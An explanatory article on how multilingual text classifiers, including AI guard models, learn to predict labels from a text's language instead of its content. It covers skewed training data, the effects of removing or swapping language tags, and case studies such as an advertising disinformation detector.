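# Language shortcuts in text classifiers: when a model reads the language instead of the content

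## What a language shortcut is and when a classifier learns one

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter returns "spam" or "not spam", and a program that sorts product reviews may return a number of stars. A guard model, which screens the prompts people send to an AI system or the answers they get back, returns "safe" or "unsafe". Developers seldom write the rules by hand. They collect example texts, called the training set, attach the correct label to each, and run a training procedure that finds rules connecting texts to labels. They keep a separate collection, the test set, out of training and measure accuracy as the share of its texts that the classifier labels correctly.

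A language shortcut is a learned rule that predicts a text's label from its language when the task calls for judging its content. A multilingual classifier can learn one when labels are unevenly distributed across languages, which is called language-label skew. For example, if most of the unsafe texts in a training set are in Portuguese and most of the safe ones are in Finnish, the classifier can get most labels right by telling Portuguese from Finnish. Jung and van der Plas (2024), in *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, point out that such skew encourages a model to rely on language, and that it can be large in data from real use even though curated benchmarks often avoid it.

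### Why training rewards any clue that works

During training, a procedure compares the classifier's output on each example with the correct label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The error depends only on the predicted and correct labels, not on the reason for the prediction, so a word that merely accompanies a label can reduce the error as much as a word that justifies it. The usual test set doesn't reveal this problem, because developers tend to split one collection at random into training and test parts, and both parts then contain the same coincidences.

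In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted coincidental patterns in reviews to test how much a model would rely on them. They added the word "honestly" to Yelp reviews more often as the rating rose, from none of the one-star reviews to a quarter of the two-star reviews and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. They then trained BERT, a 2018 language model that many classifiers build on, to predict the stars. It scored 63% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36% on test reviews with the pattern reversed. In another version, each review opened with a sentence such as "I wrote this review in Tokyo", with countries more frequent in high-rated reviews and cities in low-rated ones. Accuracy fell from 65% to 38% when the pattern was reversed. The places in the test reviews had not appeared in training, so the model had learned to tell countries from cities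 and had not just memorised names.

Like that country-or-city clue, language is a category that many different words can reveal. It is much easier to detect, though, because nearly every word of a text indicates it, not just the opening sentence.

### Tags, and where they come from

A language cue is anything in the input that reveals the text's language. The script is sometimes enough, as with Thai. Within one script, common short words, accents and typical letter pairs help distinguish languages. A language tag is a cue that someone has added explicitly, such as the prefix "[FR]" before a French text. Unlike the other cues, a tag is separate from the text, so a developer can delete it and leave the text intact.

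Tags became common in machine translation, where a single model that translates between many languages needs some indication of which language to produce. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) added an artificial token to the start of the sentence to name the target language. It used no token for the source language, on the grounds that the model would learn to recognise it automatically. *Massively Multilingual Neural Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2017) adopted the method for a system that turns spelling into pronunciation. All of that system's output is in the phonetic alphabet, so the token identified the input language instead. A classifier returns a label, so a tag on its input can likewise only describe the input text.

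Both practices continue in current translation work. *MultiSlav* (2025) describes models for Slavic languages that take a three-letter target-language code before each sentence. Adding a source-language code as well made no observable difference to performance. *MERIT* (2026), which covers translation into Chinese from languages with little data, puts a source-language token before the text to help the model tell the languages apart.

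A language tag can also enter the model's input without being visible in the text. Language models represent each piece of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and add another embedding for its position in the text. *Language Embeddings for Typology and Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2021) explains that XLM, the multilingual model from *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (Lample and Conneau, 2019), also added an embedding for the language, so each piece carried a language tag. Its successor, XLM-R, dropped the language embedding. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) explains that the model handles code-switching better without it. Code-switching is when a writer changes language in the middle of a text.

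Metadata can also reveal a text's language to a classifier. A stored complaint or forum post often has fields for language, country or website beside the text. A developer who joins all the fields into one string before training puts a tag in front of every text, perhaps without realizing it. A country code or site name can indicate the language almost as well as an explicit language tag.

In ordinary tasks, a language tag apparently adds very little to what the words already reveal. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, trained small versions of BERT on two languages each, with and without a language-specific marker at the end of every sentence. They then trained the models in one language to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in the other language. With the marker, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.2% in Spanish, stayed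 at 59.6% in Hindi and fell from 65.7% to 65.3% in Russian. However, the task training used only one language and the test data contain the same sentence pairs in every language, so the labels were not skewed by language. The result shows that these models did not need a tag, but not how much damage a tag does when the labels are skewed.

### The language-only baseline

Before training anything, a developer can work out how much accuracy the shortcut is worth. The language-only baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label of the text's language:

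language-only baseline = Σ over languages *l* of P(*l*) × max over labels *y* of P(*y* | *l*)

Here P(*l*) is the share of texts in language *l*, and P(*y* | *l*) is the share of those texts with label *y*. For each language, we multiply the share of its texts that have the most common label in that language by P(*l*), then add up the results.

We can compare the language-only baseline with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label in the whole collection. The language-only baseline can never be lower, because a rule that can choose a different label for each language can also choose the same label for all of them. If it is higher, the data are skewed and knowing the language alone improves accuracy. If the two are equal, the data may still be skewed. For example, if 90% of texts in one language and 60% in another, equally common language are safe, always guessing "safe" scores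 75%, and so does guessing by language. A classifier that outputs probabilities can still use the difference between the languages.

### A worked example

A guard model might be trained on equal numbers of texts in two languages, A and B. Perhaps the developer collected the A texts mainly from abuse reports and the B texts mainly from everyday conversations, and 90% of the A texts are unsafe, compared with 10% of the B texts. Half of all the texts are unsafe, so checking the overall label counts would not reveal the imbalance between languages. Yet labeling every A text unsafe and every B text safe would be correct for 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 90% of the texts, which is the language-only baseline.

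Suppose the model can also extract a signal from the content. In each language, A and B, this signal points to the correct label for 80% of unsafe texts and 80% of safe texts. For 1,000 texts, the counts are as follows.

| Language and content signal | Texts | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, signal points to "unsafe" | 370 | 360 | 10 |
| A, signal points to "safe" | 130 | 90 | 40 |
| B, signal points to "unsafe" | 130 | 40 | 90 |
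| B, signal points to "safe" | 370 | 10 | 360 |

In the middle two rows, language and content point to different labels. Of the 130 texts in A whose content points to "safe", 90 are unsafe, so the most accurate guess is "unsafe". The counts are reversed for texts in B whose content points to "unsafe", so the most accurate guess for them is "safe".

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of a label after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under that label than under the other. A text in A starts at 9 to 1 for "unsafe". A content signal that is four times as probable for a safe text as for an unsafe one divides those odds by 4. That leaves 9 to 4, or a 69% probability of "unsafe", so the content signal is too weak to outweigh the language.

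So the most accurate possible classifier for these data ignores content. It scores 90% on a test set with the same skew, where a content-only model would score 80%. A developer who compared the two on that test set would wrongly choose the language rule. On a language-balanced test set, in which each language has the same mix of labels (here half unsafe and half safe), the language rule is right for half the texts in each language, so its accuracy drops to 50%. The content-only model still scores 80%.

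The 90% accuracy also doesn't show which texts the guard model gets wrong. Its 100 mistakes per 1,000 texts are all 50 safe texts in A, which it would block, and all 50 unsafe texts in B, which it would let through. The content-only model makes 200 mistakes, but it passes 40 of the 50 safe texts in A and catches 40 of the 50 unsafe texts in B.

### When language overrides content

Suppose the skew is weaker, with 70% of texts in A and 30% of texts in B unsafe, and the content signal is unchanged. Before the content is considered, the odds that a text in A is unsafe are 7 to 3. If the content points to "safe", the odds fall to 7 to 12, a probability of 37%, so the best guess is "safe". The same reasoning applies in B, so the best classifier follows the content in both languages. It scores 80% on both the skewed and balanced test sets, while a language-only baseline scores 70% on the skewed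 set.

However, a skew too weak to change the predicted labels can still affect which texts are blocked. When the content points to "unsafe", the probability that the text is unsafe is 90% in A and only 63% in B. This difference has no effect if the operator blocks every text that is more likely unsafe than safe, but if the operator blocks only texts above 75%, the guard model will never block anything in B.

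In this example, let *s* be the share of the more common label within each language and *r* the reliability of the content signal. Language overrides content when *s*/(1 − *s*) > *r*/(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *s* > *r*. If *s* is 90% and *r* is 80%, language determines the prediction. Content determines it instead if *s* falls to 70% or *r* rises to 95%.

When the skew differs between languages, the comparison applies to each language separately. If 90% of texts in A are unsafe but B is evenly split, the best classifier labels everything in A "unsafe" and follows the content in B. Its accuracy is 85% on test data with the same skew and 65% on a language-balanced test set. A classifier can therefore judge content fairly well in some languages and ignore it in others, and its average accuracy over all the languages doesn't show the difference.

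The strength of the content signal varies from text to text. An explicit threat might give odds of hundreds to one, which no ordinary skew can outweigh, while a vague or ironic remark might give barely 2 to 1. A real classifier would probably follow the content on clear texts and the language on doubtful ones. The content signal may also be less reliable in a language with little training data, where a milder skew is enough to outweigh it. Early in training, before the classifier has learned much about the task, the content signal is hardly better than chance. Almost any skew then makes language the better clue, provided that the model can recognise the language.

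### How easily a model recognises the language

The worked example assumed that the classifier can always identify the language of a text, which a tag guarantees. Research on language identification shows how accurately a program can do this without a tag.

Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, built a language identifier that uses little more than vocabulary. It stores how frequent each word piece is in each language and picks the language whose frequencies make the text most probable, ignoring how neighbouring pieces depend on one another. They tested it on Wikipedia paragraphs of roughly 100 characters or more in 235 languages. Pogăcean and Avram (2026), in *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis*, report figures for shorter texts. They compared the frequencies of letters and letter pairs in six languages that use the Latin alphabet: English,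 German, Dutch, Romanian, Hungarian and Turkish.

| Length in characters | Six Latin-alphabet languages | 235 languages |
|---|---|---|
| under 50 | 84.0% | – |
| 50–150 | 95.6% | – |
| 101–150 | – | 93.0% |
| over 150 | 100% | – |
| 151–200 | – | 94.1% |
| 201–300 | – | 95.8% |
| 301–500 | – | 96.8% |

The perfect score for six languages comes from a test set of only 260 texts, but Pogăcean and Avram found much the same pattern on roughly 250,000 sentences from other sources, with scores of 99–100% above 150 characters. Most written material is long enough for this. In *CommonLID* (2026), a collection of web text for testing language identifiers, the average line has 219 characters in German, 184 in Arabic and 172 in Portuguese. The language is less certain in texts under 50 characters, such as one-line chat messages. Dutch scored 78% at that length, though Turkish still scored 100%.

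A classifier needs few examples to learn to tell languages apart. Meister and colleagues reached 69% accuracy over the 235 languages with five training texts per language, and 93% with fifty. The method matters, since the widely used classifier fastText reached 11% and 68% on the same data. Still, a classifier's training set usually has far more than fifty texts per language and far fewer than 235 languages.

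A classifier built on a pretrained language model can use information about language that the model already holds. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) examined Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, with a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they hold. The probe could identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in from the vectors at any of the model's 16 layers. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. It scored about 1.00 on Thai, which shares its script with no other language in the data, and about 0.76 on Hindi, which shares the Devanagari script with several others.

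They also compared sentences with the same meaning in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the early, middle and late layers, about 99% of the sentences were closest to the average vector for their own language. Because the content was identical across the three versions, only language could explain this grouping. The result comes from one small model, and it does not prove that a classifier uses the language information. But that information is readily available for a classifier to learn from during training if it helps predict the labels.

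*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) notes that existing language identification tools still fail to identify most of the world's languages consistently in writing. Closely related varieties are hard to tell apart. On 14 regional varieties of five languages or language groups, such as Belgian and Swiss French, Meister and colleagues' identifier reached an average F1 of 0.72. It also did badly on unfamiliar material, scoring 0.42 on short user-written sentences in 201 languages after training on Wikipedia.

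A classifier with a skewed training set has an easier task than any of these language identifiers, because it only has to separate the languages where one label dominates from those where another does. If the first group uses Cyrillic and the second uses Latin script, a single letter is enough to tell them apart. For most texts of a sentence or more in well-documented languages, the classifier could therefore still learn the shortcut if the tag were deleted. The tag adds the most information when the words are ambiguous, as in very short messages and in closely related languages that share a script, such as Hindi and its neighbours.

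## The view that language tags should be removed and the model tested again

The most direct response to a language shortcut is to delete the language tags, train the classifier again and compare the scores. The argument for this is that a tag is often a leak, meaning information that helps predict the label in the collected data but will be missing, or will mean something else, when people use the system. A developer may train a guard model on stored texts that all have a language field, then run it on live messages that have none. The field can also be wrong. If an app fills it in from the phone's settings, a French message from a phone set to English is marked "[EN]".

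Sometimes the sender can choose the tag. In the two-language example, where 90% of texts in A and 10% of texts in B are unsafe, a guard model that follows the tag passes everything marked B, so a sender can get an unsafe text in A past the model by marking it as B.

Tags are also easy to remove with a search-and-replace. If the task legitimately depends on the language, the classifier can usually still identify it from the words.

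That last point also counts against the view, because it means the shortcut can survive the tag's removal. Checking whether it has survived is harder than it looks, and the answer depends on how the developer removes the tag and what they compare the result with.

### Changing the tag at test time

The quickest procedure is to delete the tags from the test set and measure the trained classifier's accuracy again. But the classifier was trained only on tagged texts, so accuracy may fall either because it relied on the tags or because untagged input differs from its training data.

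In the two-language example, two classifiers could both follow the tag on every tagged text but score differently once the tags are deleted. The first uses the content when there is no tag, so it scores 80% on untagged texts. The second has learned "unsafe if the tag is A, otherwise safe", so it labels every untagged text "safe" and scores 50%. On the skewed test set, deleting the tags lowers the first classifier's accuracy by 10 points and the second's by 40.

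A second procedure replaces every tag with the same token, which is meant to be neutral. This keeps the length of the text and the position of each word. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masked words instead of deleting them because a model can use length as information. But a constant token is only neutral if the classifier has learned to treat it that way. A token that never occurred in training can push the prediction in any direction. Marking every text "[EN]" doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier has already learned a meaning for that tag.

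One remedy is to train the model on the neutral token before the test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes masked fine-tuning, in which the model trains on partly masked texts so that it has already seen masking when it is tested. For language tags, a developer could replace the real tag with the neutral token in a random half of the training texts. In the two-language example, the classifier should then learn to follow the tag when there is one and the content when there isn't. The developer can then fairly compare its results with and without the tag after a single training run.

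The third procedure swaps the tags, so texts in A carry the tag for B and the reverse. Both tags are familiar to the classifier and the text stays the same, so any change in the prediction comes from the tag. If only the tag reveals the language, every prediction flips, and accuracy on the skewed test set falls from 90% to 10%. Accuracy on a language-balanced test set stays at 50% despite the flips, so developers need to count changed predictions as well as correct ones.

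Even counting flipped labels can miss an effect. With the milder skew of 70% and 30%, swapping the tags flips no labels, but it can lower a text's probability of "unsafe" from 90% to 63%, which may put the text below the operator's blocking threshold.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measures shifts of this kind by using a language model to edit a suspected cue out of a text while preserving the correct label, then comparing the classifier's probabilities before and after. The study tested BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, both trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten surface cues statistically linked to labels in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. The odds of one label were about ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", yet neither model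 relied on that cue. A skewed tag is therefore a reason to test whether the classifier uses it, but doesn't prove that it does.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can't hold every other property of a text fixed. Swapping the language tag is a cleaner experiment because it leaves the words unchanged. But when the words also reveal the language, the swap creates a mismatch. A Finnish text tagged as Portuguese is a combination absent from the classifier's training data, so the input is still partly unfamiliar.

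### Retraining without the tag

The fourth procedure removes the tags from both the training and test sets and trains a new classifier. The main argument for retraining comes from image recognition. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) began with an image classifier that was right 76.7% of the time. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New copies of the classifier, trained on images damaged in the same way, scored 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for a fairly good classifier, and most of the original drop came from unfamiliar input.

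Retraining without the tag avoids this problem because the new classifier is trained only on untagged texts. The drawback, as Hooker and colleagues concede, is that the developer now measures a different model from the original. A tag swap is the better test of whether a classifier already in use follows the tag. Retraining shows what the same data and training method produce without the tag.

In the two-language example, the effect of removing the tags depends on whether anything else reveals the language. If nothing else does, the retrained classifier has to rely on the content, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on the skewed test set and rises from 50% to 80% on the balanced one. If the words reveal the language as reliably as the tag did, the retrained classifier learns the same rule from the words, and the scores stay at 90% and 50%.

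The table gives accuracy on the skewed test set, then on the balanced one.

| What reveals the language | What the original classifier uses | Correct tags | Swapped tags | Retrained without tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag only | Tag | 90% / 50% | 10% / 50% | 80% / 80% |
| Tag and words | Tag | 90% / 50% | 10% / 50% | 90% / 50% |
| Tag and words | Words | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% | 90% / 50% |

The middle row is the difficult case. Retraining the classifier without the tag moves the shortcut from the tag to the words, so removing the tag does not solve the problem, even though the swap shows that the original classifier depends entirely on the tag.

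A drop in the usual test score can therefore be a good sign, if it means the classifier has lost a shortcut. But accuracy would also fall if the tag had been helping the classifier understand the text, and the balanced score distinguishes the two cases. A developer who looked only at the skewed test set would see the 10 points lost in the top row as damage and might put the tags back.

If accuracy doesn't drop after the tags are removed, that proves little. Hooker and colleagues explain that the model may never have used the removed input, or the same information may have been available elsewhere. They demonstrated the second possibility with artificial data in which four of 16 input values carried the same information about the label, so accuracy might not fall until all four were removed. Madsen and colleagues give the example of the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking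 "great" changes nothing, because "liked" is still there. Their solution is to mask the most important words, retrain, identify which words are important to the new model, mask those too, and repeat. This works less well for language cues, because nearly every word is one, and a developer who masked them all would have no content left to classify.

Between these extremes, a text's words reveal its language only some of the time. Suppose they allow a correct guess between A and B for a share *a* of texts. A text that looks like A is then unsafe with probability 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), or 0.1 + 0.8*a*. The retrained classifier follows language instead of content when this probability exceeds 80%, the reliability of the content signal, which requires *a* to be above 87.5%. If *a* is 84%, the classifier follows the content and scores 80% on both test sets. If *a* is 95%, it follows the language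 and scores 86% and 50%. The six-language identifier described earlier scored about 84% on texts under 50 characters and nearly 96% on texts of 50–150 characters. So removing the tag might be enough for one-line chat messages but not for paragraphs.

This calculation assumes that the language is equally hard to guess for every text. If it were obvious in 68% of the texts and the others gave no hint, guesses would still be right 84% of the time. The retrained classifier would then use the shortcut on the obvious texts and score 87% and 60%, so removing the tags would partly fix the problem.

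### Masking random tokens as a control

Any change to the input can move the scores, so the developer needs to know how much of the effect is specific to the tag. The usual control is to mask the same number of randomly chosen tokens, which for a one-token tag means one per text. Hooker and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both use random removal as their baseline, and count an input as important only if removing it does more harm than removing a random one. Suppose masking a random token changes 3% of predictions. If masking the tag changes 4%, the tag has little special influence, but if masking the tag changes 40%, it clearly matters.

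Developers who retrain the model need the control too. Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, masked random tokens while training three models to judge the sentiment of mixed Spanish and English text. The F1 score of one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was 0.49 with no masking, 0.54 with 10% of tokens masked and 0.46 with half masked. Multilingual BERT did best with half masked. The masked tokens were random, so these changes had nothing to do with removing a language cue, but a developer who saw a five-point change after masking tags could easily attribute it to the loss of the cue. Part of the variation may be chance, because Xu and colleagues give only one score per setting, whereas Hooker and colleagues trained five copies at each setting to check for this.

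A random word is an imperfect control for a tag, because a tag always stands in the same place and adds nothing to the sentence. A closer control would be to train a classifier on texts that each begin with a random, meaningless prefix, then remove the prefix and test the classifier again. Any change in the scores would come from the change in format alone.

Removal can also create a new cue. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained image classifier can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. The same problem arises with language tags when only some languages had them. If a collection tags every language except English, replacing the tags with a neutral token still marks exactly the non-English texts. The developer has to either delete the tags or add the neutral token to every text.

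*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) criticises the method on other grounds, reporting that its scores have a persistent bias related to blurriness. That criticism concerns benchmarks that rank methods for finding important inputs. It has less force here because the developer already knows where the tag is.

### Scores with and without a tag

Few studies have measured the effect of removing language tags from a classifier with skewed labels. Most available comparisons examine whether adding a tag helps, and they report ordinary test scores, which can't distinguish better understanding from a better shortcut.

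The marker experiment by K and colleagues is one of the more carefully controlled. The marker made little difference on the sentence-pair task (XNLI). They also tested how well the models find names of people, places and organisations. Adding the marker changed the F1 score from 62.6 to 62.2 in Spanish, from 62.9 to 61.0 in Hindi and from 54.2 to 55.7 in Russian. These changes have no consistent direction, and they are small given that repeated runs of the same model typically varied by about 0.5 to 1.5 points.

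All the task training was in one language, so the marker was the same in every training example and couldn't help predict any label. The experiment therefore supports the claim that removing a tag does little harm, but it can't show any benefit because there was no shortcut to remove.

*Experiments with Universal CEFR Classification* (2018) trained a single classifier to grade learners' texts in several languages on a European proficiency scale. Using word sequences as input, the classifier scored 0.721, compared with 0.719 when it was also given the language. The scores may be close because the language didn't matter or because the word sequences already revealed it.

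Other comparisons favour tags. In *Multilingual Text Classification for Dravidian Languages* (2021), a language descriptor raised the average score from 0.7125 to 0.7170, although one of the three scores in that average fell. *1Cademy at Semeval-2022 Task 1* (2022), a shared-task entry, also reports a benefit from language tags, but the task was to find a word from its definition.

In *Leveraging Language Identification to Enhance Code-Mixed Text Classification*, Takawane, Phaltankar and colleagues (2023) report much larger gains. They labelled each word with its language in social media posts that mix Hindi and English. They did this because the tag can help a model understand the content, which is a real objection to removing tags. For example, "bus" means "enough" in a Hindi phrase written in Latin letters, but a vehicle in an English one. The team trained seven models on five datasets,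 with no tags and with tags in two positions. The tagged version had the higher F1 score in 57 of 70 comparisons, and on one sentiment dataset the gains were around 15 points or more for every model.

These figures need caution because the tagged and untagged versions also differed in the number of passes through the training data and in other settings. Some untagged models have an F1 score higher than both their precision and their recall, which is arithmetically impossible, and several rows of results are identical for two different datasets. On the hate speech dataset, most F1 scores were higher with tags, but five of the seven models had higher accuracy without them. Takawane and colleagues did not compare how often each label occurred with different mixtures of Hindi and English, so some of the gain could come from a shortcut.

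### Misleading signatures

*Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (Uluslu, Kew and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to a wrong-tag test on large language models. The task was to identify each writer's native language in a set of 440 English essays by native speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. The proper evidence is linguistic, such as grammar mistakes and phrases translated literally from the first language.

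The researchers signed some essays with a name and address, such as an Italian name and a language school in Milan. They added a stereotyped remark to others, for example about espresso and never drinking cappuccino in the afternoon. The addition either matched the writer's real native language or pointed to another one. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to disregard names, addresses and cultural references.

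They also tried a version of the constant-token procedure, using software to find the names of people, places and organisations and replace each with "REDACTED". The table shows F1 scores before and after redaction, averaged over the four languages. Random guessing would score about 25.

| Added to the essay | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.7 / 71.1 | 96.5 / 96.4 | 93.9 / 92.7 |
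| Matching signature | 97.8 / 69.6 | 100.0 / 96.0 | 99.6 / 92.7 |
| Misleading signature | 13.6 / 69.8 | 24.6 / 95.6 | 23.0 / 93.2 |
| Misleading stereotype | 50.5 / 49.0 | 31.0 / 28.3 | 20.1 / 21.2 |

Adding a misleading signature reduced models that had been right almost every time to the level of guessing or below. On a second set of 400 essays, models scored 12 to 19 when a misleading signature was added. The models' explanations did not mention the signature and often cited grammar rules that don't exist. Asking a model to ignore a cue is evidently no substitute for removing it, at least for these models from 2024 and 2025.

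Redaction undid the damage from signatures almost completely but did nothing about the stereotypes, which contain no names to redact. Similarly, a program can find and delete a language tag, but the cue in ordinary words has no clear boundary. Redaction also barely changed the scores on unmodified essays. Uluslu and colleagues suspect that such essays often contain cultural references that help the models. If so, the stable scores would not show that the models had been judging grammar.

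A stricter form of removal used separate prompts to list each essay's errors in grammar, vocabulary and idiom. A final prompt then asked the model to identify the writer's native language from those lists, without the essay. Llama 3.3 70B scored about 73 with either kind of misleading addition, but it also scored only 73.7 on unmodified essays, 23 points below the direct method. Some of that loss may come from removing cues that had inflated the original score, and some may come from the lists leaving out real evidence of the native language.

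The experiment differs from a language shortcut in two ways. All the essays are in English, and the models learned the link between names and nationalities in their general training, not from a skewed set of labels. The experiment also involved no retraining, so it shows how strongly a model can follow an added cue but not what a classifier learns once the cue is gone.

### Masking the words themselves

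Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (*Topics to Avoid*, 2019) did retrain, but they removed words instead of tags. They also studied native-language identification, using English Reddit posts by native speakers of ten different languages. They trained a neural network on roughly 260,000 posts from forums about Europe. It correctly classified 52.5% of new posts from those forums, but only 25.7% of posts from unrelated forums.

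The words most strongly associated with each native language explained much of the gap. They were mostly geographical, such as "sweden" and "stockholm" for Swedish speakers. Kumar and colleagues masked the top 20 words at test time, then trained a new classifier on posts with those words masked.

They also tried to make the classifier ignore topical words without deleting them, which they call demoting. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict from the classifier's internal vectors which native languages a post's topical words are associated with. They then trained the classifier to predict the label while keeping the adversary from doing better than a uniform guess, and alternated the two steps. This failed with one adversary because the classifier stored the same information in a different form, so they added a new adversary in each round.

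| Classifier | Forums about Europe | Other forums |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Original, top words masked at test time | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| Retrained with top words masked | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Topical words demoted | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| Topical words demoted, top words masked at test time | 38.7% | 21.6% |

On the European forums, masking these words at test time lowered the original classifier's score by 19.7 points. Retraining reduced the loss to 13.8, so nearly a third of the apparent reliance on the words was an effect of unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues found a larger distortion of the same kind in images. The demoted classifier lost only 10.1 points when the words were masked, which suggests that it relied on them less. It still used some of them, since one analysis found "greece", "romania" and "finland" among its most influential words. Kumar and colleagues did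 not mask random words for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of each loss masking any words would have caused.

The results for other forums are less encouraging. The original classifier remained the best there, although removing the topical words should have helped if they were only a shortcut. Demoting those words did help on a second collection, student essays by speakers of 11 languages. It raised accuracy from 58.3% to 60.4% on essay questions held out of training and barely changed accuracy on questions seen in training.

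One likely reason for the disappointing Reddit result is that Swedish authors mention Sweden more often than Greek authors do in almost any forum. Such words are rarer outside the European forums, but they still predict the right label when they occur. This makes the other forums closer to a second skewed test set than to a balanced one, and removing a shortcut doesn't improve a classifier's accuracy on a skewed test set.

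## The view that labels should be balanced within each language

Deleting a language tag leaves the labels skewed across languages, so a retrained classifier can still improve its predictions by inferring the language from the words. On a second view, the skew itself is the problem, and developers should correct it in the training data. If every language has the same mix of labels, knowing the language doesn't help a classifier predict the label, even if every text still carries a tag.

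Ravuru and Srivastava count a label *y* and an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated when P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*) in the training data. Under this definition, if the attribute is language, balancing means making P(*y* | *l*) equal to P(*y*) for every label *y* and every language *l*. The labels don't have to be equally common, so a collection in which 30% of the texts in each language are unsafe is balanced.

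*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) supports the claim that skew is the cause. The experiment used artificial facts, such as people's birth years, expressed in two languages, and varied how well the language predicted the answer. Models got better at transferring facts between languages as this correlation weakened, even when no fact appeared in both languages. Recalling facts differs from classifying texts, but the proposed explanation matches the earlier point about classifiers that language helps most early in training, before the model has learned the task itself.

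### A disinformation detector that learned one language

Criteo places ads on other companies' websites and wants to keep them off sites that spread disinformation. *Multilingual Disinformation Detection for Digital Advertising* (Trsťanová, El Manouzi and colleagues, 2022) describes its system for ranking suspicious sites so that human reviewers can check the worst. The disinformation examples came from 60 sites already on a blocklist, and the trustworthy ones came from reputable media that the team picked by hand. All the pages dealt with one topic, and 53% were disinformation. The training set had 17,473 pages and the test set had 1,925.

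The pages were in several languages, but disinformation on this topic was much more common in one of them, which the team identifies only as language 24. That language had almost no trustworthy pages.

The team measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen disinformation page gets a higher score than a randomly chosen trustworthy page, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and the AUC is 1 when every disinformation page ranks above every trustworthy one.

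XLM-R, trained on the pages' text, reached an AUC of 1. This surprised the team, so they looked at the scores by language. The table gives the average score for each kind of page, where a higher score means a higher predicted likelihood of disinformation.

| Model | Trustworthy, language 24 | Trustworthy, other languages | Disinformation, language 24 | Disinformation, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
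| XLM-R, fully trained on text | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.999 | 0.333 |
| XLM-R, only the final classifier trained | 0.355 | 0.277 | 0.367 | 0.298 |
| Small classifier on page embeddings | 0.731 | 0.115 | 0.834 | 0.514 |

The fully trained model gave nearly every page in language 24 the same score, whatever the page said. It had become a language detector.

The reported AUC is perfect even though trustworthy pages in language 24 scored far above disinformation in other languages on average, probably because the data contained hardly any pages of either kind. The scores for disinformation in other languages averaged 0.333, with a standard deviation of 0.516. Scores between 0 and 1 can have that average and spread only if there are six or fewer of them, for example four near 0 and two near 1. If the table covers the whole test set, about 1,020 of its pages were disinformation, and all but six of those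 were in language 24. A few badly ranked pages would then lower the AUC so little that it still rounded to 1, and the language-only baseline would be close to 100%.

The second model had an AUC of 1 too, although its average scores were all below 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and this model also ranked pages in language 24 above the rest.

Criteo's preferred system uses a different input, an embedding of each web page from a version of XLM-R that the company had already trained to sort pages into categories. A small classifier predicts disinformation from these embeddings, with an AUC of 0.955. Trsťanová and colleagues conclude that the system focuses on content instead of language, because the embeddings already place all languages in a shared space.

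The averages only partly support this conclusion. In other languages, disinformation scored 0.399 higher than trustworthy pages, so the classifier was using some content. But in language 24 the difference was only 0.103. Trustworthy pages there averaged 0.731, which is 0.616 higher than trustworthy pages in other languages and also higher than disinformation in those languages (0.514). The averages for the rare combinations of language and label are uncertain because they may be based on very few pages, but they are not evidence that the embeddings removed the shortcut.

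The system was still useful for finding sites to review. Reviewers checked the 300 highest-ranked sites out of about 4,000 and blocked 26 that Criteo's outside providers had missed. But a ranking that favours one language is a problem even with human reviewers, because they never see disinformation that ranks too low.

As possible remedies, the team suggests translating the whole training set into one language or ensuring it contains a broad mixture of languages. A mixture must include the missing combinations, namely trustworthy pages in language 24 and disinformation in other languages. Adding more disinformation in language 24 or more trustworthy pages in other languages would strengthen the skew.

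### The same task with and without skew

Criteo had no balanced version of its data, so it couldn't measure how much the skew had hurt performance. Jung and van der Plas started with balanced collections. For each task, they drew two training sets of the same size, one balanced and one deliberately skewed, that shared as many texts as possible.

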